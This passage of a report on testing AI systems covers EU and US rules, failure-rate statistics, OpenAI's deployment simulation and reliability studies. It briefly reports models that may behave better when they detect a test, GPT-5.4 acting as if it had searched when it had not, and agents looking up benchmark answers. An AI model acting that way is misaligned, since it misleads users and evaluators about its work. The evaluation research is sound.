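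A critic can now say exactly which part of this is wrong. Any of the claims could turn out to be false, and people could reasonably argue that the limits are too loose. The hospital might be wrong to expect no attack, for example if relatives use patients' accounts.

### What the rules require before use

The main European and American rules require evidence before a sensitive use begins, but they don't set an acceptable failure rate. The EU's AI Act comes closest. The European Commission's *Article 9*, in the consolidated text of July 2026, requires the provider of a high-risk system, usually its developer, to test it before sale against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its purpose. The provider must therefore choose a pass mark in advance, but the Act doesn't specify how high it should be. The provider must also consider foreseeable misuse and reduce the remaining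 risk to a level "judged to be acceptable", though the article doesn't specify who makes that judgement.

The European Commission's *Article 15*, in the version of April 2026, is vaguer. It requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. High-risk systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, a claim that no test could refute. They must also resist outsiders who try to alter their behaviour, including with inputs designed to cause mistakes. Providers must declare accuracy levels in the instructions for use, but the article does not require them to do the same for robustness. A buyer may therefore receive a figure for ordinary accuracy but none for resistance to attack.

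None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union postponed them because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include some decisions about public benefits, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. The postponement took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. A system of a type already lawfully on the market by the relevant date can generally stay there without meeting the requirements, unless its design changes significantly. Anyone buying a system in late 2026 should therefore ask for the test results in the contract, since the supplier may have no legal duty to produce them.

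If the hospital assistant counts as a medical device, its position in Europe is less settled. The amended Act allows the Commission to limit parts of Articles 9 to 15 where product law already gives equal protection, and the Commission has until August 2027 to specify where. The Commission has also proposed moving medical devices to a different section of the Act's list of product laws, as LexisNexis' *European Commission seeks to ease AI Act burden* (2025) reports. Articles 9 and 15 do not apply directly to products in that section.

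The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is still asking how to test medical devices that use generative AI. It issued a discussion paper on the subject on 18 August 2026, with comments due by 19 October. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, stresses that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and counts 26 questions for comment. WSGR's *FDA Introduces a Potential Review Architecture for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes the approach under discussion, in which a device would undergo benchmark tests of basic competence and then some form of clinical confirmation.

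The FDA wants a new approach because generative AI may have too many possible inputs and outputs for the usual testing on a representative sample, according to the agency's explanation quoted in RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*. There are certainly too many to test every kind of input, but this is less of an obstacle to estimating an average failure rate, because the precision of a random sample depends on its size and hardly at all on the number of possible messages. The greater difficulties for the hospital are that it has no real messages to the assistant to sample before launch, and that confirming a rate of one in 100,000 takes a very large sample. The agency is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before approval in return for closer monitoring afterwards, according to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical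 Devices* (2026), which would mean patients bear some of the risk while the evidence is collected.

US government agencies must already test "high-impact" AI before using it, under the White House Office of Management and Budget's memorandum *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). The White House still listed the memorandum in July 2026, with no replacement. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a significant effect on matters such as people's rights, safety or access to government services. The tests must reflect expected real-world outcomes. An agency without access to the model itself can query the service and observe the answers, or give the supplier test data and obtain the results. The agency must also compare the expected benefit with its existing process, have someone who did not work on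 the system review the assessment, and get a signature from the official who accepts the risk.

The memorandum sets no maximum failure rate. It requires agencies to have a plan for discontinuing high-impact AI that is not performing "at an appropriate level", so the official who signs has to decide what is appropriate. An agency's chief AI officer can also waive a requirement in writing, for example because it would unacceptably impede critical operations, and small, short pilots are exempt.

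Much depends on whether an agency classifies a use as high-impact. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026) reports that the government's personnel office advised in August 2026 that AI which supports the evaluation of job applicants is probably not high-impact. The benefits office would struggle to argue this for an agent that changes bank details itself. It might succeed for one that only summarises letters for an official, even though a wrong summary could still cost a claimant money.

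Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply or stop using the system. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports that the Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the compliance details for its 90 deployed high-impact uses, while NASA said its only such use had proper guardrails but its inventory listed the independent review as unfinished. Months later, auditors examined five high-impact systems that help the tax service choose which cases to work on. According to ExecutiveGov's *TIGTA Recommends IRS Improve AI Risk Documentation*, two had no impact assessment and four had no record of data quality tests, although staff said they had checked the data. An assessor should therefore ask to see the documents even when an agency says it complies.

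The 2025 memorandum does not cover AI that is part of a national security system. For these systems, OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) refers agencies to documents such as the defence department's strategy for responsible AI and its Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapon systems. OMB sets no test or failure rate of its own for them. The exclusion depends on the system, not the department that runs it. A military department that used the mail-reading agent for routine housing requests would generally have to follow the civilian rules, but those rules would not cover the same agent inside a classified intelligence network.

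## Estimating how often ordinary use goes wrong

The hospital claims that at most one in 100,000 of its assistant's drafts is seriously harmful. To test this, it could run a random sample of patients' messages through the assistant and have clinicians count the harmful drafts. If the claim is true, there will be very few and quite possibly none, so the hospital needs to know what it can conclude from a test that finds no harmful drafts.

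### What a clean test shows

Suppose the system fails with probability *p* on each trial and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is then (1 − *p*)^*n*, which shrinks as *p* grows. If a test of *n* trials finds no failures, it rules out with 95% confidence any failure rate above the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%.

The value of *p* is the solution to (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. This is the rule of three. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) credits it to a 1983 medical article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. After 3,000 clean trials, the failure rate is probably below one in 1,000.

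For the hospital, 3/*n* has to be at most one in 100,000, which takes 300,000 clean trials, or about eight weeks of messages at 2 million a year. If nobody reviewed the drafts, the assistant itself would have to meet the limit of one in a million, which would take 3 million clean trials, or 18 months of messages.

With one failure in *n* trials, the 95% limit is about 4.7/*n*, so the hospital would need 474,000 trials instead of 300,000. It should choose one of these plans before it starts, because extending the test whenever a failure turns up gives a bad system extra chances to pass.

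Good systems can also fail the test. An assistant that writes one harmful draft in 300,000 has a third of the failure rate the hospital allows, but only a 37% chance of completing 300,000 trials without a failure. To have a 95% chance of passing, it would need a failure rate of about one in 6 million. A longer test that allows a few failures is fairer to the supplier but costs more.

### Similar prompts and unreliable graders

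Few organisations have 300,000 real messages, so testers often write a few templates and generate many variants of each. Results for variants of the same template tend to match. If the assistant safely handles one question about a missed insulin dose, it will probably handle the same question safely with a different name and age, so the tester learns little from the second answer.

Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of variants per template and *ρ* is the correlation between the results for two variants of the same template. With 100 templates, 30 variants of each and a correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 15.5, so the 3,000 prompts provide about as much information as 194 independent ones. If the test finds no failures, the rule of three then gives an upper limit of about 1.5% on the failure rate, rather than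 the 0.1% it would give if all 3,000 prompts were treated as independent.

Kaur calls this correction a first-order heuristic and recommends a beta-binomial model, in which each template has its own failure rate. For the same 3,000 prompts, that model gives a limit of about 0.75%, half the heuristic's figure but still more than seven times the naive one. With either method, the tester cannot estimate the correlation from a test without failures. The tester can instead use an estimate from an earlier version that did fail, or assume the worst and count each template once, which here would give a limit of 3%.

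Reports don't always make clear what counts as a trial. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2, which reported four harmful results on 328 prompts. Anthropic had sampled five answers to each prompt, or 1,640 in total, but the card counted prompts, not harmful answers. The share of prompts that can produce a harmful answer is useful to know, but a user receives one answer at a time, and readers can't calculate the rate per answer from the card.

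Testers also have to judge the answers. At a minute per draft, two clinicians would each need 5,000 hours to read 300,000 drafts, so most testers use another language model as a grader. Suppose a million answers contain ten true failures. A grader that catches all ten but wrongly flags just 0.1% of good answers would also raise about 1,000 false alarms, so only about 1% of its flags would be correct. Subtracting the expected 1,000 false alarms doesn't help, because the actual number typically varies by about 32 either way through chance alone, which is more than the ten failures.

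People can reread all 1,010 flagged answers, but they won't see the failures that the grader missed. If the grader catches only half of all failures, a clean result from 300,000 trials is no stronger evidence than a clean result from 150,000 trials with a grader that catches every failure. The hospital can measure the share it catches by giving it drafts that clinicians have already judged harmful and counting how many it flags.

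### How much a clean test should change an assessor's mind

The rule of three gives an upper limit on the failure rate after a test with no failures. An assessor may also want to know how much such a test should change their opinion of whether a system is dangerous, which Kaur calculates in a July 2026 preprint. The preprint has a single author and its harm rates are assumptions, but most of its mathematics is simple enough to check by hand.

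Kaur compares two possibilities. In one, the system is dangerous and fails at a rate *p*ᵤ. In the other, it is acceptable and fails at a lower rate *p*ₛ, which in most of the examples is half of *p*ᵤ. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the test result if the system is dangerous divided by its probability if the system is acceptable. For a clean test, the ratio is

((1 − *p*ᵤ)/(1 − *p*ₛ))^*n*.

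The assessor multiplies their odds from before the test by this ratio to get their odds after it. A ratio near 1 means the test provided almost no evidence.

A test with no failures can be strong evidence that a common failure is acceptably infrequent, but very weak evidence for a rare one. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If a failure rate of one in 1,000 is dangerous and one in 2,000 is acceptable, a system with the dangerous rate is 0.77 times as likely to get through all 520 without a failure as a system with the acceptable rate. An assessor who thought the two rates equally likely would use this likelihood ratio to lower the probability of danger from 50% to about 44%. If the rates are instead 1% and 0.5%, the ratio is 0.073 and the probability of danger falls to about 7%.

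One failure in the 520 prompts would give a ratio of about 2 × 0.77, or 1.54. The factor of 2 is there because a system that fails twice as often is twice as likely to fail on any given prompt. Which result is stronger evidence depends on how common the failure is. For small rates, the logarithm of the clean ratio is about −*np*ᵤ/2, and the logarithm of the one-failure ratio is about ln 2 − *np*ᵤ/2. These are equal in size when the dangerous rate *p*ᵤ is (ln 2)/*n*, or about 0.69/*n*, which is one in 750 for 520 prompts. At lower dangerous rates, one failure is stronger evidence than a clean test. At one in 10,000, it is about 26 times as informative, measured by the logarithm of the ratio.

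At higher rates the clean test is more informative, so Kaur argues that critics have gone too far in dismissing safety benchmarks. The argument is right about common failures, but the comparison behind it is weaker than it sounds. As Kaur notes, once the dangerous rate exceeds about one in 375, a single failure in 520 prompts becomes evidence that the system is acceptable. A system that fails 1% of the time should fail about five times in 520 prompts, so one failure is fewer than expected. A single failure therefore counts against the system, but less strongly than a clean test counts in its favor, only when the dangerous rate is between about one in 750 and one in 375.

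The hospital's 300,000 clean trials are also weaker evidence by this measure than they seem. Their likelihood ratio for a failure rate of one in 100,000 against one in 200,000 is 0.22, which separates the two rates only weakly. The trials can rule out rates well above the limit, but they can't show that the assistant is comfortably below it.

The evidence needs to be stronger when a mistake would do more harm. In one of Kaur's examples, a regulator starts from even odds and considers releasing a dangerous system 100 times as bad as delaying an acceptable one. It should therefore release the system only if the likelihood ratio is 0.01 or less. Reaching that ratio takes 915 prompts without a failure if a dangerous system fails on 1% of prompts, but 92,097 if it fails on one in 10,000. Kaur also calculates that a test of at most 100,000 prompts can't even halve the odds of danger, despite finding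 no failures, if a dangerous system fails on fewer than about one prompt in 72,000. This limit comes from the number of prompts available, so an organisation with millions of past messages can go further, but a developer testing for help with biological weapons doesn't have that many realistic requests.

The same reasoning applies to people who try to break a system. Suppose a team would break 90% of dangerous systems and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails to break a system, the odds that the system is dangerous fall by a factor of nine. If the team would also break 85% of acceptable systems, its failure lowers the odds by a factor of only 1.5, and if it would break 90% of both kinds, its failure doesn't change the odds. These percentages are Kaur's hypothetical examples, not data from a real team. They show why a high attack success rate doesn't by itself make a test informative. A test's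 value depends on how differently the attack performs against the two kinds of system, which Kaur calls discrimination.

To measure how well an attack discriminates, the tester has to try it on one reference system known to have the weakness and another known to be acceptable. Few developers publish even the result for the weak system, according to Kaur, and the result for the acceptable one is harder to obtain. The tester must also count an expert's 100 messages as one trial if the expert adjusted each message in response to the last answer. A second trial would need a different person, or at least nothing carried over from the first.

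All these calculations assume that trials are independent, that the grader's standard stays fixed, that the system behaves in the test as it would in use, and that the test prompts resemble real ones. Kaur compared AdvBench and another benchmark, HarmBench, with 9,089 real chatbot queries and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. This is to be expected of sets of harmful requests, and they may well resemble what attackers send, but finding no failures on them does not put an upper limit on how often ordinary users will see one.

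### Replaying real conversations through a new model

Developers can avoid much of this mismatch by testing on conversations that users have already had. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI does this before it releases a new model:

1. They draw a uniform random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations from users who allow it, and remove identifying details.
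2. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages, and the new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. For each kind on the list, they fix the instructions for an automated grader and count the replies that it marks as violations. The share of violations is the forecast for the new model.
5. After the release, they run the same grader on real conversations with the new model and compare the results with the forecast.

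Step 5 makes this unusually good evidence because outsiders can hold the developer to a number. Models also seem unable to recognise the replayed conversations as a test, so a model that behaves better when it detects a test would have little opportunity to do so. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether conversations came from an evaluation, it said yes for 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones, but for about 99% or more of those from each traditional test.

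The main trial of the method in OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) covered 20 kinds of misbehaviour by GPT-5.4. The researchers fixed their forecasts before looking at the real rates, although they had updated their software after the model's release. The paper reports that, across several GPT-5 models, the median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. For a true rate of 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would therefore be about 7 or 15 in 100,000.

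The worst forecast was too low by a factor of 21. GPT-5.4 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues predicted this would happen 1.7 times per 100,000 replies, but it happened 35.2 times. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and the real product, not to changes in what users asked. If they are right, better engineering of the simulation should reduce these forecasting errors.

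Surprisingly, the simulation forecasts were no more accurate on average than assuming that the new model would misbehave exactly as often as the old one, although they were closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, they were closer in 8 of 11 cases. Those cases matter most, but nobody knows which they are until after the release.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) applies the method to a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol. It forecasts that about 8.6 in every 100,000 replies will break the company's rules on harassment. It also gives a median error of a factor of 1.2, which OpenAI calculated by simulating GPT-5.5 on GPT-5.5's own conversations and comparing the result with what GPT-5.5 had done. This error measures how faithfully the simulation reproduces the product. A forecast for a new model can also be wrong because users start asking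 for different things, so the figure doesn't show how accurate the GPT-5.6 Sol forecast is. OpenAI could not check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 either, because it had changed the simulation too much since making them.

The harassment figure has other limits. It covers only what the model writes, as judged by an automated grader, and OpenAI warns that the grader may be imprecise for rare behaviour. The reported rate is 8.6 violations in 100,000 replies. A grader that wrongly flagged one good reply in 10,000 would produce about 10 false alarms in 100,000, more than the number of violations. The sample also excludes conversations with images or audio and users who don't let the company use their data. An average over ChatGPT's users is weak evidence of how often violations would occur with a hospital's patients.

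OpenAI does not expect the method to measure failures that happen less than once in 200,000 messages, and recommends deliberate attacks and other targeted tests for those. The hospital's limit for drafts, one in 100,000, is only just within the range the method can measure.

The hospital could still copy the method, since it has its own past messages from patients. If the assistant looks up medical records, the hospital would have to supply each record as it stood when the message arrived. Otherwise, the assistant might use a November record to answer a question about a March prescription. The benefits office has a harder job, because it can't let an untested agent change real bank details. Williams and colleagues addressed this problem by having a second model imitate the tools, which they tried on 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's staff. A third model was then given a real and a simulated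 session and had to pick the real one. It did no better than chance when the imitating model could consult the original session, the code as it stood then, and a store of past tool responses.

Outside auditors have no access to OpenAI's conversations. When the researchers replayed WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, their estimates were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 when they used recent private data. An auditor could use public chats to tell a common problem from a rare one, but the estimates are hardly precise enough to check a limit like the hospital's.

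### Forecasting failures too rare to appear in the sample

A model may pass a test even though some of the prompts could have made it fail. Because a language model draws its words at random, it may refuse a request during the test but comply once in 10,000 attempts. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses these small probabilities to forecast failures too rare to appear in the test sample.

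The researchers estimate, for each prompt in the sample, the probability *P* that the model responds with the forbidden behaviour. They convert it into a score, −ln(−ln *P*), which rises as *P* rises. They then use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to predict the highest flood in a century from a few decades of records. The theory suggests that the highest scores should fall roughly on a straight line when each is plotted against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score higher. The researchers fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to the number of prompts expected in real use.

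Suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 has a one in 1,000,000 chance of producing the behaviour, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a one in 10,000 chance. The straight line implies that ln *P* shrinks toward zero by the same proportion with each tenfold increase in prompts, here by a third. The riskiest prompt in 10,000 would then have a chance of about one in 460, and the riskiest in 100,000 about one in 60. A developer who had tested 1,000 prompts and seen no failures would have good reason to expect some after release.

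Jones and colleagues tested this on requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with up to 100,000 machine-written prompts for each. In most tests they calculated the probability that the model would write one particular harmful sentence, which takes much less computation than sampling thousands of answers but misses every other way of giving the same help. Their forecasts for the riskiest prompt were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. When they used 900 prompts to forecast for 90,000, the figure was 86%. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, which is the more dangerous error.

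In these tests, the sample and the later prompts came from the same source, and no attacker adapted to the model's answers. Two later studies show how much the shared source matters.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, applied the method to real users' chatbot prompts that are labeled toxic in WildChat. They scored each prompt by the probability that the reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast for the worst prompt was too low for all eleven models they tested. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

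Their explanation is that the line describes only the kinds of prompt in the sample. In another of their experiments, 0.32% of the prompts had been optimised by an algorithm to extract a password, and these were the most likely to succeed. A sample of 44 prompts usually contained none of them, while a set of 891 usually contained at least one. Even a carefully fitted line can't predict the effect of a kind of prompt that is missing from the sample. At the hospital, a sample of 10,000 messages would probably miss a combination of drugs that comes up once in 100,000.

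Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model until the forecast becomes accurate. This reduced the squared error by a factor of about 60 in the password experiment and about 3 on the toxic prompts. They tried it only on models with up to 8 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. The training also needs many examples of the kinds of prompt that will appear later.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) report a more favourable result in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They estimate the probability that a prompt produces any harmful answer, rather than one chosen sentence. They alter the model's internal signals so that it gives harmful answers more often, sample from the altered model, and weight each answer by how likely the original model was to write it. This method matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers.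 However, it requires access to the model's weights, which customers of OpenAI or Anthropic don't have.

From these estimates for 30% of a set of 7,725 prompts, the researchers accurately predicted the worst-case risk for the other 70%. But the set consisted of 309 harmful requests, each in 25 wordings, and the researchers split it at random, so practically every request had some wordings in both parts. The test therefore could not show how well the predictions hold for new kinds of requests. The second part was also little more than twice the size of the first, whereas a developer may need to forecast for a thousand or a million times as many prompts as it has tested.

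On this evidence, a high forecast is a good reason to delay a release, because it is based on near misses that actually happened. A low forecast is a much weaker reason to go ahead, because it depends on the sample containing every kind of prompt that could cause serious trouble.

### Failure rates too low to test

Aircraft engineers have faced the same problem. The usual target for a critical aircraft system is less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, confirming that takes 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years on a single machine. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA made this argument in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They also rejected the popular workaround of having separate teams write several versions of a program and multiplying the versions'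 failure rates. The multiplication is valid only if the versions fail independently, and experiments had found that separately written programs often fail on the same inputs.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). They showed that someone who starts with no firm opinion about a program, and then sees it run for some period without failing, should give it only an even chance of running for the same length of time again without failing. They also found that other evidence, such as experience with similar products and the quality of the development process, could not justify confidence in failure rates as low as one per billion hours.

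The hospital's limit is far less strict than an aircraft's and can be tested, but a public chatbot's may not be testable. To show with 95% confidence that failures will average no more than one a year, a tester needs three years' worth of use without a failure, however heavy the use is. A service with a billion conversations a week would need more than 150 billion conversations without a catastrophic answer to show that it averages at most one a year. The model would also have to stay the same for those three years, but OpenAI went from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 in less than a year.

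The hospital avoids this difficulty by relying on its staff to stop 90% of the harmful drafts, which it can test by mixing 29 harmful drafts into their queue. If the staff catch all 29, the hospital can be 95% confident that they catch at least 90%, because staff with a lower catch rate would have less than a 5% chance of a perfect score (0.9^29 is just under 5%). But Butler and Finelli's warning about multiplying failure rates applies here too. If the assistant's rare harmful drafts are also unusually convincing, staff will miss more than a tenth of them, so the test should use drafts that the assistant itself got wrong in testing rather than invented errors.

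## Testing changed wording, unfamiliar cases and real users

Testing the hospital's assistant on a random sample of last year's messages shows how well it answers questions as those patients wrote them. It doesn't show whether the answers would still be good if a patient misspelled a drug name, wrote in Spanish or digressed about a holiday, or whether the nurse would ignore a good draft or send a bad one. Testers can check the effect of wording by altering the questions, but they have to watch people use the system to learn what they do with the answers.

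### Does the wording matter?

Testers take questions with known answers and write several versions of each that should get the same answer. They can paraphrase a question, add spelling errors, translate it, insert an irrelevant detail, ask it at the end of a long conversation or, if it is multiple-choice, reorder the options. They then compare the answer to each version with the answer to the original.

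They have to compare question by question, because a change of wording can turn some right answers wrong and some wrong answers right, and these partly cancel out in the average. Suppose the hospital tests 200 questions and gets these invented results:

| Version | Right answers | Right became wrong | Wrong became right | Share that flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 184 (92%) | | | |
| Original, run again | 184 (92%) | 4 | 4 | 4% |
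| Paraphrased | 182 (91%) | 9 | 7 | 8% |
| With spelling errors | 180 (90%) | 8 | 4 | 6% |
| After a long conversation | 174 (87%) | 14 | 4 | 9% |
| With an irrelevant detail | 170 (85%) | 18 | 4 | 11% |
| In Spanish | 160 (80%) | 26 | 2 | 14% |

Average accuracy over the six versions, excluding the repeat run, is 87.5%. The worst version, Spanish, scores 80%, so patients who write in Spanish get a wrong answer two and a half times as often as those who use the original wording. The hospital should report both figures, along with the number of questions that the assistant gets right in every version. If that number is 138, at least one ordinary variation produces a wrong answer for nearly a third of the questions.

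The repeat run is needed because some answers flip even when nothing changes. If a change of wording makes no difference on average, flips should be equally likely in both directions, which is what McNemar's test checks. A split at least as uneven as 9 to 7 would occur by chance about four times in five, so the paraphrases did no detectable harm. A split at least as uneven as 26 to 2 would occur by chance about three times in a million.

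Someone who knows the subject must check that the versions are equivalent, especially if a language model wrote them. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o write variants of test questions. In one of their examples, the question is about the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A variant is about the population of Paris, so the model no longer has to identify the country and its capital.

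The test also needs pairs of questions like those of Li and colleagues, in which one small fact reverses the right answer, because an answer that stays the same isn't necessarily good. If a patient adds that she is pregnant, for example, the advice about her medicine may have to change.

Results in one subject may not carry over to another. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* found no detectable difference in scores between two languages, or between published questions and newly written ones. However, the models scored close to full marks on these multiple-choice questions, so any difference would have been hard to detect. On the hardest questions, models from different developers made identical errors, so a hospital could not rely on a second model to catch the first one's mistakes.

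### Getting it right every time

If a system succeeds with probability *p* on each run and the runs are independent, the chance that it succeeds on all of *k* runs is *p*^*k*. A system that succeeds 95% of the time has a 36% chance of succeeding on all of 20 runs. To have a 95% chance of succeeding on all 20, it would need to succeed 99.7% of the time.

Some benchmarks report the chance that at least one of *k* runs succeeds, which is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, where *p* is the chance that a single run succeeds. A system that succeeds 60% of the time has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in five runs, but an 8% chance of succeeding in all five. The 99% figure is useful to a programmer who can try five versions of a program and keep the one that works, but not to a benefits claimant whose bank details an agent changes once.

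Two very different agents can both score about 95% on a test that runs each letter once. One has a 5% chance of failing each time it reads a letter, while the other always fails on the same 5% of letters and always handles the rest correctly. If the benefits office ran each letter 20 times, the first agent would handle about 36% of letters correctly all 20 times, and the second would do so for 95%. The second is much easier to manage, because the office can find out which letters it fails on and send them to a person.

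Published measures of spread need checking before they are used as evidence of consistency. *Performance Evaluation of Large Language Models in Multilingual Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* ran five models ten times on each question and treats Claude Sonnet 3.7's low standard deviation, 0.34 against 0.48 for Llama 3.3, as a sign of consistency. But when answers are scored as right or wrong, the standard deviation across all answers is √(*p*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is accuracy. Claude's accuracy of 87% gives 0.34, and Llama's 64% gives 0.48. The other three models also fit the formula almost exactly, so the standard deviations add no information beyond accuracy.

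### How reliable recent agents are

Rabanser and colleagues, who work at Princeton, measured repeatability properly. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on 165 general research tasks and 26 simulated airline customer-service tasks. Each model did every task five times, and then again with reworded instructions, faulty tools and altered data formats. The researchers scored four dimensions of reliability:

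- consistency, meaning similar outcomes, actions and costs when the same task is repeated;
- robustness, meaning accuracy that holds up when instructions, tools or data formats change;
- predictability, meaning stated confidence that matches actual success;
- safety, meaning few broken rules and little harm when the agent does break one.

A task's score for consistency of outcome is (2*p̂* − 1)², where *p̂* is the share of runs that succeeded. Five successes out of five score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Five failures also score 1, because an agent that always fails is consistent. On Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the most accurate agent succeeds 80% of the time and scores 0.85 for consistency of outcome, which implies that it succeeded on some runs and failed on others for between 16% and 23% of tasks. An agent that succeeds only 27.6% of the time scores 0.69, almost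 the same as the 0.71 of an agent that succeeds 71.1% of the time.

Rewording the instructions lowered agents' accuracy more than breaking their tools did. The tracker divides accuracy on reworded instructions by accuracy on the originals, and the results range from 0.76 to 0.96. An agent that completes 75% of tasks as first written and scores 0.84 would complete about 63% when a user types the request casually, with abbreviations and typos. The ratio understates how much behaviour changed, because tasks that the agent newly fails are offset by tasks that it newly completes.

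Most agents scored close to 1 with faulty tools, but the test may have been too easy. The software injected a fault into 20% of tool calls. According to the published pseudocode, it then retried the call up to three times before passing an error to the agent. Given the stated chances of recovery, an error would reach the agent on only about 2% of calls.

Newer models, especially Claude, were better at estimating how often they succeed overall. They were less good at identifying which tasks they had failed. When one success and one failure were picked at random, the tracker's agents had given the success higher confidence between 54% and 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A hospital that checked only the drafts to which its AI assistant gave low confidence could therefore miss many of the bad ones.

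The newest models broke fewer rules in the customer-service tasks, and their most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. GPT-4o, a much older model, judged the violations, which makes the exact rates less trustworthy.

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid gains in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability. The reliability gains look small partly because the overall scores, which run from 0.69 to 0.87, include measures on which nearly every model was already close to 1 and had little room to improve. The more useful finding for a buyer is that accuracy is a poor guide to consistency. The results come from one software set-up per benchmark and exclude deliberate attacks and the latest models, including Claude Opus 4.8, which Princeton had not yet tested.

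While checking their software, the researchers found that agents could look up some of the answers, either in a file left accessible to them or on websites that host copies of the tasks. They blocked access to both before the final tests. A question may also have appeared in a model's training data, which is harder to rule out, so a good score on familiar questions may not carry over to unfamiliar ones.

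### Exam questions with the answer removed

Medical exams are a common source of such scores. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took 100 multiple-choice questions from a standard medical test and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was the right choice for 68 of them. Six models then answered those 68 questions in their original and changed forms.

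All six models did worse on the altered questions. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 63 right answers to 57, o3-mini from 65 to 54, and Llama 3.3 from 55 to 29. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o each lost between 18 and 25, though the article's text and table differ on which model lost how many. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, which lost least, were the two models built to reason at length before answering.

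Bedi and colleagues suggest that the models rely on familiar patterns of answers instead of reasoning through the case. Another possible explanation is that the models have absorbed the exam habit of choosing the best option on offer, so they may pick the second-best treatment when the best is missing. Doctors might do the same, but the study didn't test them. The size of the drop matters more to a clinic than its cause, because real patients often have conditions that fit none of the obvious answers.

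Developers have since replaced all six models, and nobody appears to have published results for their successors on the same questions. In *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models*, four somewhat newer models (GPT-5, Grok-4, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) answered between 95.6% and 97.2% of 793 ordinary Japanese medical exam questions correctly. But those questions still had their correct answers among the options, so the scores don't show whether the weakness remains. A hospital could test its own model for it by altering a hundred questions and having a clinician check the changes.

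### When the public asks a chatbot

A worried person's message seldom contains everything needed to answer it, in the right terms, as an exam question does. Bean, Payne and colleagues at the University of Oxford (2026) studied this difference in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. They gave 1,298 people in Britain medical scenarios written by doctors and asked them what might be wrong and what to do, from treating themselves at home to calling an ambulance. They randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group whose members could use whatever they normally would at home.

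On average, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3% when they received the full scenarios directly. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%, no better than the control group on either measure.

The accuracy fell at two points. Many people left out details that a doctor would have asked about, because they didn't know which ones mattered, so the models mentioned a relevant condition in only about two-thirds of the conversations. Many users then failed to pick it out from the other possibilities the model had listed, or did not act on it. Wording also affected the advice. Two people described the symptoms of the same kind of brain haemorrhage in very similar messages, and the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie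 down in a dark room.

The researchers also had a language model play the patient, which is far cheaper than recruiting people, but the simulated conversations did not predict how real people would fail. This is a reason for caution about Princeton's customer-service results, which also relied on simulated customers.

The participants were acting out scenarios, and people in real pain might describe it in more or less detail. All three models are now out of date, and nobody appears to have repeated the trial with current ones. A newer model could close part of the gap by asking better questions, but a higher exam score would not show this.

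### When clinicians get advice as they work

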